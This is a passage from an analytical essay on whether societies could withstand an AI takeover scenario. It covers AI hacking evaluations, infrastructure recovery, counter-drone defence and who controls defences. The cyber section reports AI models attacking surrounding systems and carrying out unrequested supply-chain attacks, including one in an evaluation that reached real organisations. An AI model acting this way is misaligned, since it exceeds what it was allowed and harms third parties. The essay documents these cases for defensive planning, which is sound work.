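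By September 2026 he himself saw the transition as the primary problem, according to Crowdfund Insider (2026), which quotes him as "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term". He was discussing whether AI would make the price of Bitcoin collapse. About 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, so he has a financial interest in the answer but has also backed his view with his own money. However, Bitcoin's programmers can publish a new version of its software and ask users to install it, while a water company may have to wait until a pump stops before it can install an update.

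### What AI could do by late 2026

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, evaluated the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated takeover of a company network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

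Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the range most relevant to power and water, which simulates a network with operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial machines. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network range in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network range in three of ten.

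Each model had only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year instead of threefold. Both newer models exceeded both trends.

These tests were easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI gave the models initial access to small networks that had no active defenders, and did not penalise them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

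OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own next model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems;
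- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Power companies' staff use browsers and operating systems, though breaking into these is not the same as disabling a power station. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its own product. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such restrictions delay wider access to these capabilities, though perhaps not for long, since AISI found that models anyone can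 download were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Refusals also don't stop an AI that attacks on its own initiative. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs instead of solving a very hard task, while Astra never did. But later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach victims through a supplier they trust. Good behaviour in one test evidently doesn't reliably predict behaviour in another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond simulation during a routine AISI evaluation, pursuing a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

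### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Developers have the same tools and have used them. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded after some companies received early access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its model to this work, so some of the increase may reflect spending rather than greater skill.

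A search of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, directly supports Buterin's endgame. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Defenders should expect results like this after thoroughly searching a limited amount of code, although few programs have had as much attention as curl.

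Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it. Suppose a utility's suppliers normally announce 10 serious flaws a month and its engineers can install 12 fixes. If announcements rose as they did in May, 36 would arrive each month and the backlog would grow by 24, reaching nearly 300 after a year. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a fix may increase the danger for those who are slow to install it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

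Faster patching is hardest for industrial control equipment. The small computers that open valves and switch circuits often stay in service for 15 to 30 years, longer than some of their makers stay in business. They run day and night, and installing a fix may mean stopping the machinery. The manufacturer usually has to confirm first that the fix won't disrupt the equipment, since a controller that freezes can be as dangerous as one an attacker has taken over. If a plant installs fixes only at its annual maintenance shutdown, a flaw announced on a random day stays unpatched for six months on average.

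Some older controllers also execute any command that reaches them over the network without checking who sent it. They were designed this way, so there is no bug to find. The operator has to replace them or keep attackers off the network.

Buterin's argument therefore applies best to new software. Much of the infrastructure that keeps people alive runs on old software, and verified code in a new telephone exchange would not protect a pumping station built in 1998. A power grid's transition to verified code could last as long as its existing equipment does. During that time, the population's safety depends on what happens after an attacker gets in.

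### Four cases of widespread failure

Recent events give some idea of how far one failure can spread and how quickly people can recover. The last case includes two separate events in the same week.

| Event | What failed | Scale | Recovery | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | About 99% back after ten days | No |
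| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Control of voltage on the grid | Mainland Spain and Portugal, more than 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | No |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Remote control of equipment | More than 30 wind and solar farms, and a plant heating nearly 500,000 customers' homes | Power and heat continued | Yes |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Servers that connect users to email | More than 80% of these servers in North America at the worst point | Nearly 24 hours | No |
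| Optimizely, November 2026 | A supplier of code for websites | 178 organisations | About 19 hours | Yes |

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers had already crashed and could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had reached fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but those included machines at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres, because the software's buyers were organisations with important work to protect. A fault in such software can therefore affect a large share of essential computers even if it reaches few computers overall.

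Spain's blackout began when rising voltage on the grid caused protective equipment to disconnect power stations, which raised the voltage further. The country lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, roughly 60% of demand, in five seconds. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Spain's rules did not then require most wind and solar plants to adjust to changes in voltage. The rules themselves were therefore partly at fault, and a formal proof that each plant followed them would not have prevented the blackout.

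Engineers restarted two national grids within a day, but at least seven people died in events linked to the blackout, and mobile networks gradually lost service over the afternoon as the batteries at their masts ran down. The engineers also had intact equipment, working control systems, and power from France and Morocco, and an attacker would try to take away all three.

The Polish case is the only one of these in which an attacker tried to damage an energy system. On 29 December 2025, in winter weather, intruders destroyed data and disabled control equipment at dozens of sites. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, reported that operators lost remote contact with the wind and solar farms, which kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software stopped the destructive program. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written part of a program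 used against a manufacturing company in the same campaign. AI may have played a small part, but the sites were vulnerable mostly because of basic security failures such as weak logins. They also used the same make of network device, so the attackers could break into thirty sites with far less than thirty times the work needed for one.

The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 looked to some users like an attack, and flights in the United States stopped at about the same time because of problems at the aviation regulator. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a special configuration of Windows, which surfaced when maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. During the outage, Microsoft ruled out a link to "cyber or AI / agents" in a statement carried by ABP Live's *Microsoft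 Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026).

According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the defect had been on the servers for more than three months, and load tests had missed it because they used older hardware. When some servers stopped, the system automatically sent their work to others, which then stopped as well. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism for containing such failures didn't work either. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) also describes faults in the links between Microsoft's services and the AI products of OpenAI and Anthropic. A defender who planned to use AI to repair a network could have lost access to the records the AI needed.

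A real attack followed four days later. Optimizely makes a tool for testing different versions of a web page, and its customers' pages load its code automatically. The company told Krebs on Security (*Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*, 2026) that an "unauthorized party" had exploited a flaw to add malicious code to some customers' projects. The code tried to steal card details and cryptocurrency from visitors to sites including the BBC and CNN. The attack lasted about 19 hours and affected under 5% of Optimizely's customers, according to Mynavi News' *BBCやZoomなど178組織のWebサイトで不正コード配信、閲覧者に被害の恐れ* (2026).

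The attackers reached the 178 organisations through Optimizely and did not have to break into any of them. Some organisations responded quickly. Salesforce switched the tool off as a precaution and Equifax stopped using it, while HSBC said the unauthorised code was not active on its sites, according to IBTimes UK's *How Hackers Targeted 178 Websites Including CNN, Zoom and IKEA Through Optimizely* (2026). Researchers had not established how many visitors lost money or data. The attackers rebuilt their program 26 times during the day, which might suggest automation, but Optimizely did not attribute the attack to AI in its statement, and calling it an AI attack would be a guess.

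None of the five events cut off power, water and communications across a whole country for more than a day. That is encouraging, but only two were attacks, and one of those was a theft. The accidents are better evidence of how systems fail together than of what a capable enemy could do.

### Keeping services running without the software

Manual operation can restore power when control systems are compromised. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored supply by hand within about six hours. This works only if the equipment still has manual controls and enough people know how to use them. A utility with 300 substations and 60 crews, each able to look after one site, can staff only a fifth of its substations at a time, so the planner has to know which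 ones supply hospitals and pumping stations.

Local grids that can disconnect from the national network limit how far a failure spreads. A town with its own generators, batteries or solar panels can keep supplying its most important buildings if it also has equipment to balance local supply and demand. Ordinary rooftop solar panels usually lack this equipment, and most shut down in a blackout to protect repair workers.

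Restarting a whole grid is harder because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers start with a few stations that can run without outside power, often dams, and use them to start the rest, a procedure called a black start. Engineers in Portugal used a dam and a gas plant in 2025. Their time is limited because crews need to talk to each other and the batteries in substations and telephone networks may last only hours. A country that has radios for its crews and batteries that last three days has time to try again after several failed attempts.

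An attack on software can also destroy machinery, which takes much longer to repair than software. In a 2007 American government test, commands sent over a network wrecked a large diesel generator. The worst losses would be large transformers, which can weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build them to order, and buyers have recently waited two to four years. A utility can keep spares, agree with its neighbours on a few common designs, and fit simple mechanical protection that shuts equipment down in unsafe conditions, whatever the software commands.

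Buying from varied suppliers lowers the share of failures that have a common cause (the beta in the beta-factor model), unless the products contain the same component or receive updates through the same cloud service. Microsoft's planned repairs after November apply a similar idea within a single company. They would divide its servers into smaller zones so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

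### Counting compromises and days

Two numbers can summarise this check: how many independent compromises it would take to cut off an essential service nationwide, and how many days people could live without that service.

A planner counts the fewest independent break-ins that would stop the service for most of the country. Two break-ins are independent only if the attacker needs a different flaw, password or accomplice for each. Suppose a national grid would collapse if its ten largest regional operators failed. If each operator runs its own system, the count is ten. If all ten buy control software from two suppliers, the count falls to two, and if both suppliers send updates through one cloud service, it falls to one.

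The table gives the chance that an attacker achieves every compromise it needs, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Compromises needed | If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time | If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 25 | Less than 0.001% | 28% |

A count of ten protects very well against an ordinary attacker but poorly against an AI that nearly always succeeds. These figures are also optimistic, because an attacker who fails against one operator may be able to choose another. Against a superintelligence, the number of days therefore matters more than the count.

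Water usually limits how long people can survive such an outage. Many would be in serious danger after about three days without anything to drink, and taps may run dry within hours or days of a power cut, depending on how much water is in tanks above the town and how much fuel the pumping stations have. Delivering three litres of drinking water a day to ten million people by road would take 1,000 loads from 30-cubic-metre tankers every day. Delivering 15 litres each, a common humanitarian minimum that includes washing and cooking, would take 5,000.

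Other services last for different lengths of time. Mobile masts often fail within hours, hospitals may have fuel for one to four days, and most households have food for somewhat longer. In 2025 the European Commission advised households to store enough for at least 72 hours, while Sweden recommends a week. A planner should record when the worst-supplied tenth of the population runs out, since an average would hide them. The planner should also identify which item each service will run out of first. For example, a water plant with seven days of fuel but two days of disinfectant can supply safe water for only two days.

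The country passes this check if engineers can restore a basic service before people's supplies run out. Suppose an attacker wipes the controllers at 300 substations, and 60 crews can each restore one substation a day. The work takes five days, but households have only three days of water. The country could train another 60 crews, which would halve the time, or store a week of water. If a pathogen has made a third of the original 60 crews ill, the work takes seven and a half days, and a week of water is not enough.

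Planners should also assume that the attacker will interfere with repairs. Nobody did so after the accidents, but an AI hidden in a supplier's network could wipe each controller again as soon as a crew reconnected it. Planners should therefore measure restoration time in a drill where crews cut outside connections and work from copies stored offline. Buterin mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship at once, except those without networked technology. He thinks people can do better than give up networks, and he is probably right for normal times. But it is reasonable to require that pumps, substations and emergency radios can run without networks for the week after an attack.

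Both numbers are expensive to improve, but stored water, fuel and trained crews are useful no matter who finds the next software flaw. Suppose an attacker succeeds at almost every break-in, and could black out one country with a single compromise and another with ten. The first country is still safer if its people can live through two weeks of blackout and its crews can restart the grid by hand in one week, while the second has only two days of water.

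## Check whether counter-drone systems can protect whole cities

People who live through a pathogen and a long blackout could still face drones, which kill the last survivors in *AI 2027*. Real wars provide far more evidence about drones than about engineered pathogens. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). The Ukrainian military regularly publishes how many it stops.

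### How defenders stop a drone

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, breaks stopping a drone into steps that soldiers usually have only minutes to complete. They must detect a flying object, locate and track it, and identify it as hostile. Then they choose a weapon, fire, and check whether they need to fire again.

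Detection is often the hardest step. Most air-defence radars are good at spotting fast, high-flying jets but not small, slow drones near the ground. A radar also transmits, which reveals its position. Ukraine therefore adds microphones on mobile phone towers to listen for the engine of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Cameras can identify a drone's model, but not in thick fog. Radio detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, so they miss drones that fly themselves.

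An AI's drones probably would fly themselves, which also changes the value of each weapon.

| Method | Effect on a drone that needs no radio link | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the operator's signal | None | Short range; the jammer reveals its position |
| Jamming or faking satellite navigation | Sends it off course, unless it can navigate another way | Better drones carry a second system |
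| Guns | Destroy it | Short range; use a lot of ammunition |
| Rockets and missiles | Destroy it | Rockets cost up to $20,000, missiles from $450,000 to over $3 million |
| Interceptor drones | Ram it or explode beside it | Bad weather; must be fast enough to catch it |
| Lasers | Burn it or blind its camera | One target at a time; fog, dust and humidity weaken the beam |
| High-power microwaves | Disable its electronics, and those of many others at once | Range of a few kilometres; can damage friendly electronics |

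Some drones in Ukraine already escape jamming. Both armies steer some by fibre-optic cable, and Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can keep following its target if it loses contact with its operator on the final approach. Swarms that coordinate their own attacks are harder to build, and one expert told The Cipher Brief that in complex combat they are "probably a bridge too far today". A planner should still assume that jammers offer almost no protection against a capable AI, although they remain useful against a small group with shop-bought drones.

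Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwave weapons the best technology against swarms. The manufacturer Epirus claims to have downed 49 drones with one shot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Reps*. However, Epirus ran that demonstration itself, on drones it had bought, and an attacker could shield its drones' electronics by adding some weight. If the microwaves fail, the drones are already too close for defenders to try anything else.

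### Interception rates in Ukraine and the Gulf

In December 2025, Ukraine stopped 81% of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched at cities and civilian targets, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. By March 2026 the rate had reached 90%, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defense's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March* (2026). Interception rates also stayed high during large waves. UNITED24 Media's *Russia launches record number of drones at Ukraine in April* reports that crews stopped nearly 92% of 700 drones launched on 1 April, above the month's average.

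Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and more than 3,500 in September. Ukraine at first stopped only about 40% of them, an air force spokesman said in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. Later figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and in Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs*.

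| Period in 2026 | Slower drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

The speed of the jet-powered Shaheds disrupted a very successful defence. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) describes how that defence works. A radar team spots a Shahed and a crew launches an interceptor drone towards it. The operator has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, approach from behind, and ram it or set off a charge nearby. The older Shaheds fly at up to 200 km/h, so the crew has at least 15 minutes if radar spots one 50 km from a city. Estimates of the jets' speed range from about 400 to more than 800 km/h, which would cut that time to about seven and a half minutes at the lowest speed and less than four at the highest. Moskalenko thinks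 an interceptor needs to reach at least 450 km/h to catch even a jet that is turning or has slowed down to save fuel.

Ukraine has responded to jet drones with new guns, faster interceptors and fighter aircraft. The fighters play the key role, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. The share of jet drones Ukraine shoots down roughly doubled between July and November. For judging a defence against AI, the months this took matter more than the improvement, because an attacker that designs and builds new drones quickly could always be using ones the defence hasn't yet adapted to.

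The United Arab Emirates reported similar success against slower Iranian drones in 2026. *UAE says 26 drones intercepted, 8 ballistic missiles destroyed* (News, 2026) gives the official count to 10 March, when the country had detected 1,475 drones and destroyed 1,385 (94%), while 90 had fallen inside its territory. Iran's drones and missiles had killed 13 people there by 6 April, according to figures in *UAE air defences intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (Borbon, 2026). American forces have had more mixed results. When militias attacked al-Asad airbase in Iraq with two drones in October 2023, one got through and injured several soldiers.

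All these rates come from governments at war, which want to reassure their people and allies. Welsch is an independent analyst, but he too relies on Ukrainian air force reports for launches and interceptions. Decoys can also inflate the rates. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classes only 3,065 of December's 5,131 drones as strike drones. If all 987 drones that got through that month were strike drones, Ukraine stopped only 68% of the strike drones launched.

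### What each interception costs

A Patriot missile costs over $3 million and a Shahed drone as little as $35,000, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed more than 60% of the time. At $4,000 each and a 60% success rate, destroying a Shahed costs about $6,700 on average, less than a fifth of the Shahed's price.

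The attacker's cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that get through. If defenders stop 90% of $35,000 drones, each hit costs $350,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that Russia was paying roughly that much. Stopping a steady 95%, which is Ukraine's goal according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, would double that cost. But Russia has often accepted losses above 75%, as CSIS's *Drone Saturation* notes, and an AI with automated factories might accept far higher ones.

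Smaller drones favour the attacker again. A Molniya, a simple Russian drone for use near the front, cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). With the same 60% success rate, even interceptors priced at $2,300 each cost the defender about $3,800 per Molniya destroyed.

Ukraine has so far made enough cheap interceptor drones to keep its defences supplied. Its firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026, Just Security reports. At that rate and with 60% success, a month's output could destroy 18,000 drones, compared with the roughly 11,000, including decoys, that Ukrainian intelligence estimated Russia could build in August. But the interceptors have to be near the drones' route and fast enough to catch them. Interceptors' reported 70% share of Shahed kills in February applies only to the Kyiv region, according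 to Just Security. An air force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine that interceptors were downing one in three drones nationwide.

Missiles are much harder to replace. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that the war with Iran used up more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, worth over $3 billion. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* argues that jet drones threaten the cheap layer that keeps air defence affordable, though they do not defeat the missile layer. If every fast drone requires a missile, the defender will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

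### When there are too many drones

Suppose a city has 1,000 interceptors that each hit 90% of the time. If 500 drones attack, the defenders can fire two at each. Both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so about 5 drones get through. If 5,000 attack, the 1,000 interceptors destroy about 900 and the other 4,100 get through.

| Drones attacking | Interceptors per drone | Drones that get through | Share that get through |
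|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1 for every 2 drones | 1,100 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 1 for every 5 drones | 4,100 | 82% |

A tenfold larger attack therefore does about 800 times as much damage. Ukraine defended well against 700 drones in a day, but we can infer little from that about how well defences would work against 5,000 in a night, which is about as many as Russia launched in all of July 2026.

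Defenders can make their stock last longer by waiting to see whether the first shot hits. Against 500 drones, they fire 500 interceptors, find that 50 drones are still flying, and fire 50 more. Only 5 get through, the same as if they had fired two interceptors at every drone from the start, but they have used 550 interceptors instead of 1,000. Fast drones don't leave enough time for this. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but fog that obscures the view of one interceptor's camera will probably obscure the next one's too.

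### From a site to a city to a country

Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that a large airbase would need several microwave systems because each has such a short range. Over a larger area, if each system reaches 2 km and their coverage overlaps just enough to leave no gaps, each adds about 10 square kilometres of cover.

| Area to protect | Size | Systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| A large airbase | 30 km² | 3 |
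| A large city | 1,000 km² | 100 |
| A country the size of Ukraine | 600,000 km² | 60,000 |

A government could protect its 20 largest cities with perhaps 2,000 systems, but this would leave everyone in smaller towns and villages unprotected, along with most of the power lines, reservoirs and farms that the cities depend on. To defend the whole population, it would also have to cover those towns and villages or move the people who live there.

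Longer-range interceptors reduce the number of bases a country needs, but not the number of interceptors. If the interceptors at each base can reach 20 km, about 600 bases could cover the country. If each base holds 100 interceptors that stop a drone 90% of the time, the country needs 60,000 in all. But an attacker who sends 1,000 drones at one town faces only the 100 interceptors within reach, and 910 drones get through. Giving every base 1,000 interceptors would take 600,000. At $4,000 each, they would cost $2.4 billion, which a medium-sized country could afford, and factories making 1,000 a day could produce them in 20 months. The same number of Patriot missiles would cost $1.8 trillion.

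Cheap interceptors hit about 60% of the time rather than 90%, so the defender needs more of them. Firing two at each drone would stop 84% of the drones, and firing three would stop 94%. The defender must also pay for crews and sensors at all 600 bases, even though the attacker needs to concentrate its drones for only one attack.

### Attacks from inside the territory

Defenders who expect drones from abroad can save money by guarding only the city's edge, but they would need to cover the whole city if drones could be launched inside it. A round city of 1,000 square kilometres has an edge of about 112 km, which 28 of the short-range systems could cover, compared with the 100 needed for the whole city.

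Attackers can launch drones from inside the country they are targeting, as Ukraine did on 1 June 2025. Its agents hid small attack drones in wooden cabins on lorries and had them driven close to several Russian airfields, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones damaged or destroyed long-range bombers without having to cross Russia's border air defences. A drone that takes off 5 km away and flies at 100 km/h arrives in three minutes, whereas an older Shahed that crosses a border 500 km away takes two and a half hours.

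Ukrainian operators reportedly controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, so shutting those down quickly might have helped, but it would not stop autonomous drones. Searching vehicles is more promising against a small group, because the attacker's risk of being caught grows with every lorry used. If inspectors search 5% of all lorries at random, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 lorries carrying drones. A single discovery could expose the plot, provided it comes before the launch and the inspectors warn everyone else.

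Much of this protection fails against an AI that already runs warehouses, delivery fleets and factories. Consensus-1 builds and moves the machines people see every day, so it would not need to smuggle anything. Defenders would need weapons spread through every city, people with the legal authority to use them immediately, and a way to check what local factories are making.

### Drones the size of mosquitoes

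*AI 2027* also projects mosquito-sized drones from 2029. Buterin expects people to be able to defend against them "symmetrically", with both sides using similar technology, but doesn't explain how. The closest existing machines are laboratory robots such as Harvard's RoboBee, which weighs about a tenth of a gram and usually draws its power through a wire. Ten million robots of that weight, one for each resident of a very large city, would together weigh one tonne. If defenders stopped 99% of them, 100,000 would still get through.

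Centimetre-sized drones would be very difficult to find. At best, a drone's radar echo shrinks in proportion to its area, so a drone 1 cm across returns about a ten-thousandth as much as one 1 m across. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the echo's strength, so a radar that detects the larger drone at 5 km would detect the smaller one at 500 m at most. It would also detect bees.

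A symmetric defence would need sensors throughout streets and buildings that can tell machines from insects, swarms of tiny interceptors, and factories that could redesign the interceptors as fast as the attacker redesigns its drones. The attacker would still have an advantage, because it could send all its drones to one city while the defender had to protect every city. If each side had ten million drones and the defender divided its drones equally among 100 cities, each city would have 100,000 to defend against as many as ten million.

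Physical barriers look more practical. Tiny drones carry little energy, fly poorly in wind and can't easily cut through a fine metal mesh, so screens on windows and filters on air intakes would protect people indoors. A larger vehicle would probably have to carry the drones most of the way, and ordinary air defences could target it. These are guesses about weapons that don't exist yet, but they support Buterin's general preference for protecting everyone over tracking down each attacker.

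### Which attacks existing systems could absorb

A country with Ukraine's experience can withstand several hundred propeller-driven drones a night for months. In July 2026, about 640 long-range drones got through, and Russian attacks of every kind killed at least 377 civilians, by Welsch's count. That is less than one death per drone, even if drones caused all the deaths. Many of the drones were aimed at ports and power stations, and accumulated damage from drones and missiles has helped cut Ukraine's generating capacity to 22% of its level before 2014. But at this rate of deaths per drone, Russia's entire monthly production of long-range drones could not kill most of a large city's population.

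Few other countries could do as well as Ukraine at first. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that Iranian drones got past sophisticated American defences in the Gulf, and that American bases then brought in Ukrainian specialists and interceptors.

No existing system could reliably stop thousands of long-range drones sent at one city in a night, or a large wave of jets in bad weather. Cheap drones that hunt individual people would be worse. A million at the price of a Molniya would cost $1.5 billion. Ukraine stopped 91% of Molniya and Lancet drones in one week in the autumn of 2026, and at that rate 90,000 of the million would get through. Soldiers achieved that rate while defending a front line, and nobody has matched it over a city where the drones take off from the next street. An attacker with ballistic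 missiles could avoid counter-drone defences, and Ukraine stopped only 40% of those missiles in June, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defense's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats during large-scale attacks* (2026).

In *AI 2027*, the drones arrive after the pathogen, when most of the people who might operate interceptors are dead. Automation could make up for some of the missing operators. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer has combat-tested an interceptor that automates 95% of the interception process. A few healthy people could then defend a district that now needs many crews, as long as the attacker has not taken over the software.

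## Check who controls the defences and how capable their AI is

If software lets a few people defend a whole district, whoever controls that software can also switch off the defence. Under Buterin's first precondition, no single attacker would control every district. An inspector therefore needs to know who can give orders to each defence, which company keeps it running, and whether its AI is capable and honest enough to oppose the attacker.

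### Central and local command

France runs its police and gendarmerie from the interior ministry, so an attacker who controlled the ministry could stand down most of the country's officers. The United States has about 18,000 separate law enforcement agencies, and an attacker would have to win over or disable thousands of chiefs and sheriffs. But roughly half of American local police departments employ fewer than ten officers, which is too few to run a counter-drone system around the clock or investigate a sophisticated hack.

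Health services usually divide the work. In Germany, nearly 400 local health offices traced contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a national institute collected their figures. If the institute had stopped reporting, the offices could have kept tracing contacts, but none would have known how fast the disease was spreading elsewhere.

Air defence is the hardest to divide, because a jet crosses a city in minutes and crews need shared information about which aircraft are friendly. In 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British jet, killing both crew members. Short-range defence against drones suits local command better, provided the crews know where friendly aircraft are.

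Local command makes a total loss less likely, but it may increase the number of people who lose their protection. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of capturing a national command that protects everyone. If 100 cities of equal size each ran their own defences instead, the attacker would have a 40% chance of capturing each one because the cities have smaller budgets.

| Arrangement | Average share of people who keep their protection | Chance that more than half lose it |
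|---|---|---|
| One national command | 80% | 20% |
| 100 independent cities | 60% | About 2% |
| 100 cities with one supplier, which the attacker has a 20% chance of capturing | 48% | About 21% |

The independent cities do worse on average but far better in the worst case. A government that cares most about avoiding a national catastrophe could reasonably accept the worse average, then use national money and training to strengthen the weakest cities. The arrangement in the last row has the disadvantages of the other two, and it may be the easiest to adopt by accident.

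A recent American law expanded local control over drone defences. Until December 2025, only four federal departments had clear legal authority to disable a threatening drone. A police officer who jammed one over a stadium risked breaking federal laws on aircraft and radio. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill, extended this authority to trained state and local police.

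The law moves the decision to act closer to the people at risk. But officers must complete federally approved training, and their departments may use only equipment on a federal list. These rules protect airliners and phone networks from careless jamming, but they also let the federal government slow or shape local defence. An inspector could judge how much independence a department has gained by counting the officers who have finished their training and checking whether their equipment works without a connection to a federal system.

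### When local authorities share a supplier

Local command offers little protection if every authority depends on the same company. In July 2025 the satellite internet service Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the whole front lost their connections. Those units had their own commanders and drones, but they could not replace the network.

Police forces could become dependent in a similar way through ordinary purchasing. Axon, an American company that supplies body cameras and evidence storage to many police departments, bought the counter-drone firm Dedrone in 2024. A department that already stores its evidence with Axon may find it convenient to buy drone detection from the same company. Each purchase can make sense for the department, even if thousands of them create a single target. Allied countries could also come to rely on a shared supplier.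 *AI #195*, a November 2026 edition of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, lists a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO. If such partnerships came to include command systems, armies with separate chains of command could depend on one company's models.

This could happen even if the supplier is loyal, because an attacker could take over its update system or persuade its executives. An inspector can test for this common-cause failure by disconnecting the supplier for a week. During the drill, the city should be able to run the installed version, refuse an update, change the passwords and repair the equipment with its own staff. If the supplier can still log in, the city does not fully control its defences.

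Buterin's preferred alternative combines local development with open-source technology. A city that has its own copy of an AI model can run it after the developer closes or changes sides. But if 100 cities download the same model, they all share its hidden flaws. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that even hundreds of AI companies would provide much variety, because they would all train their models by similar methods on similar data.

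### How far behind the defenders' AI can be

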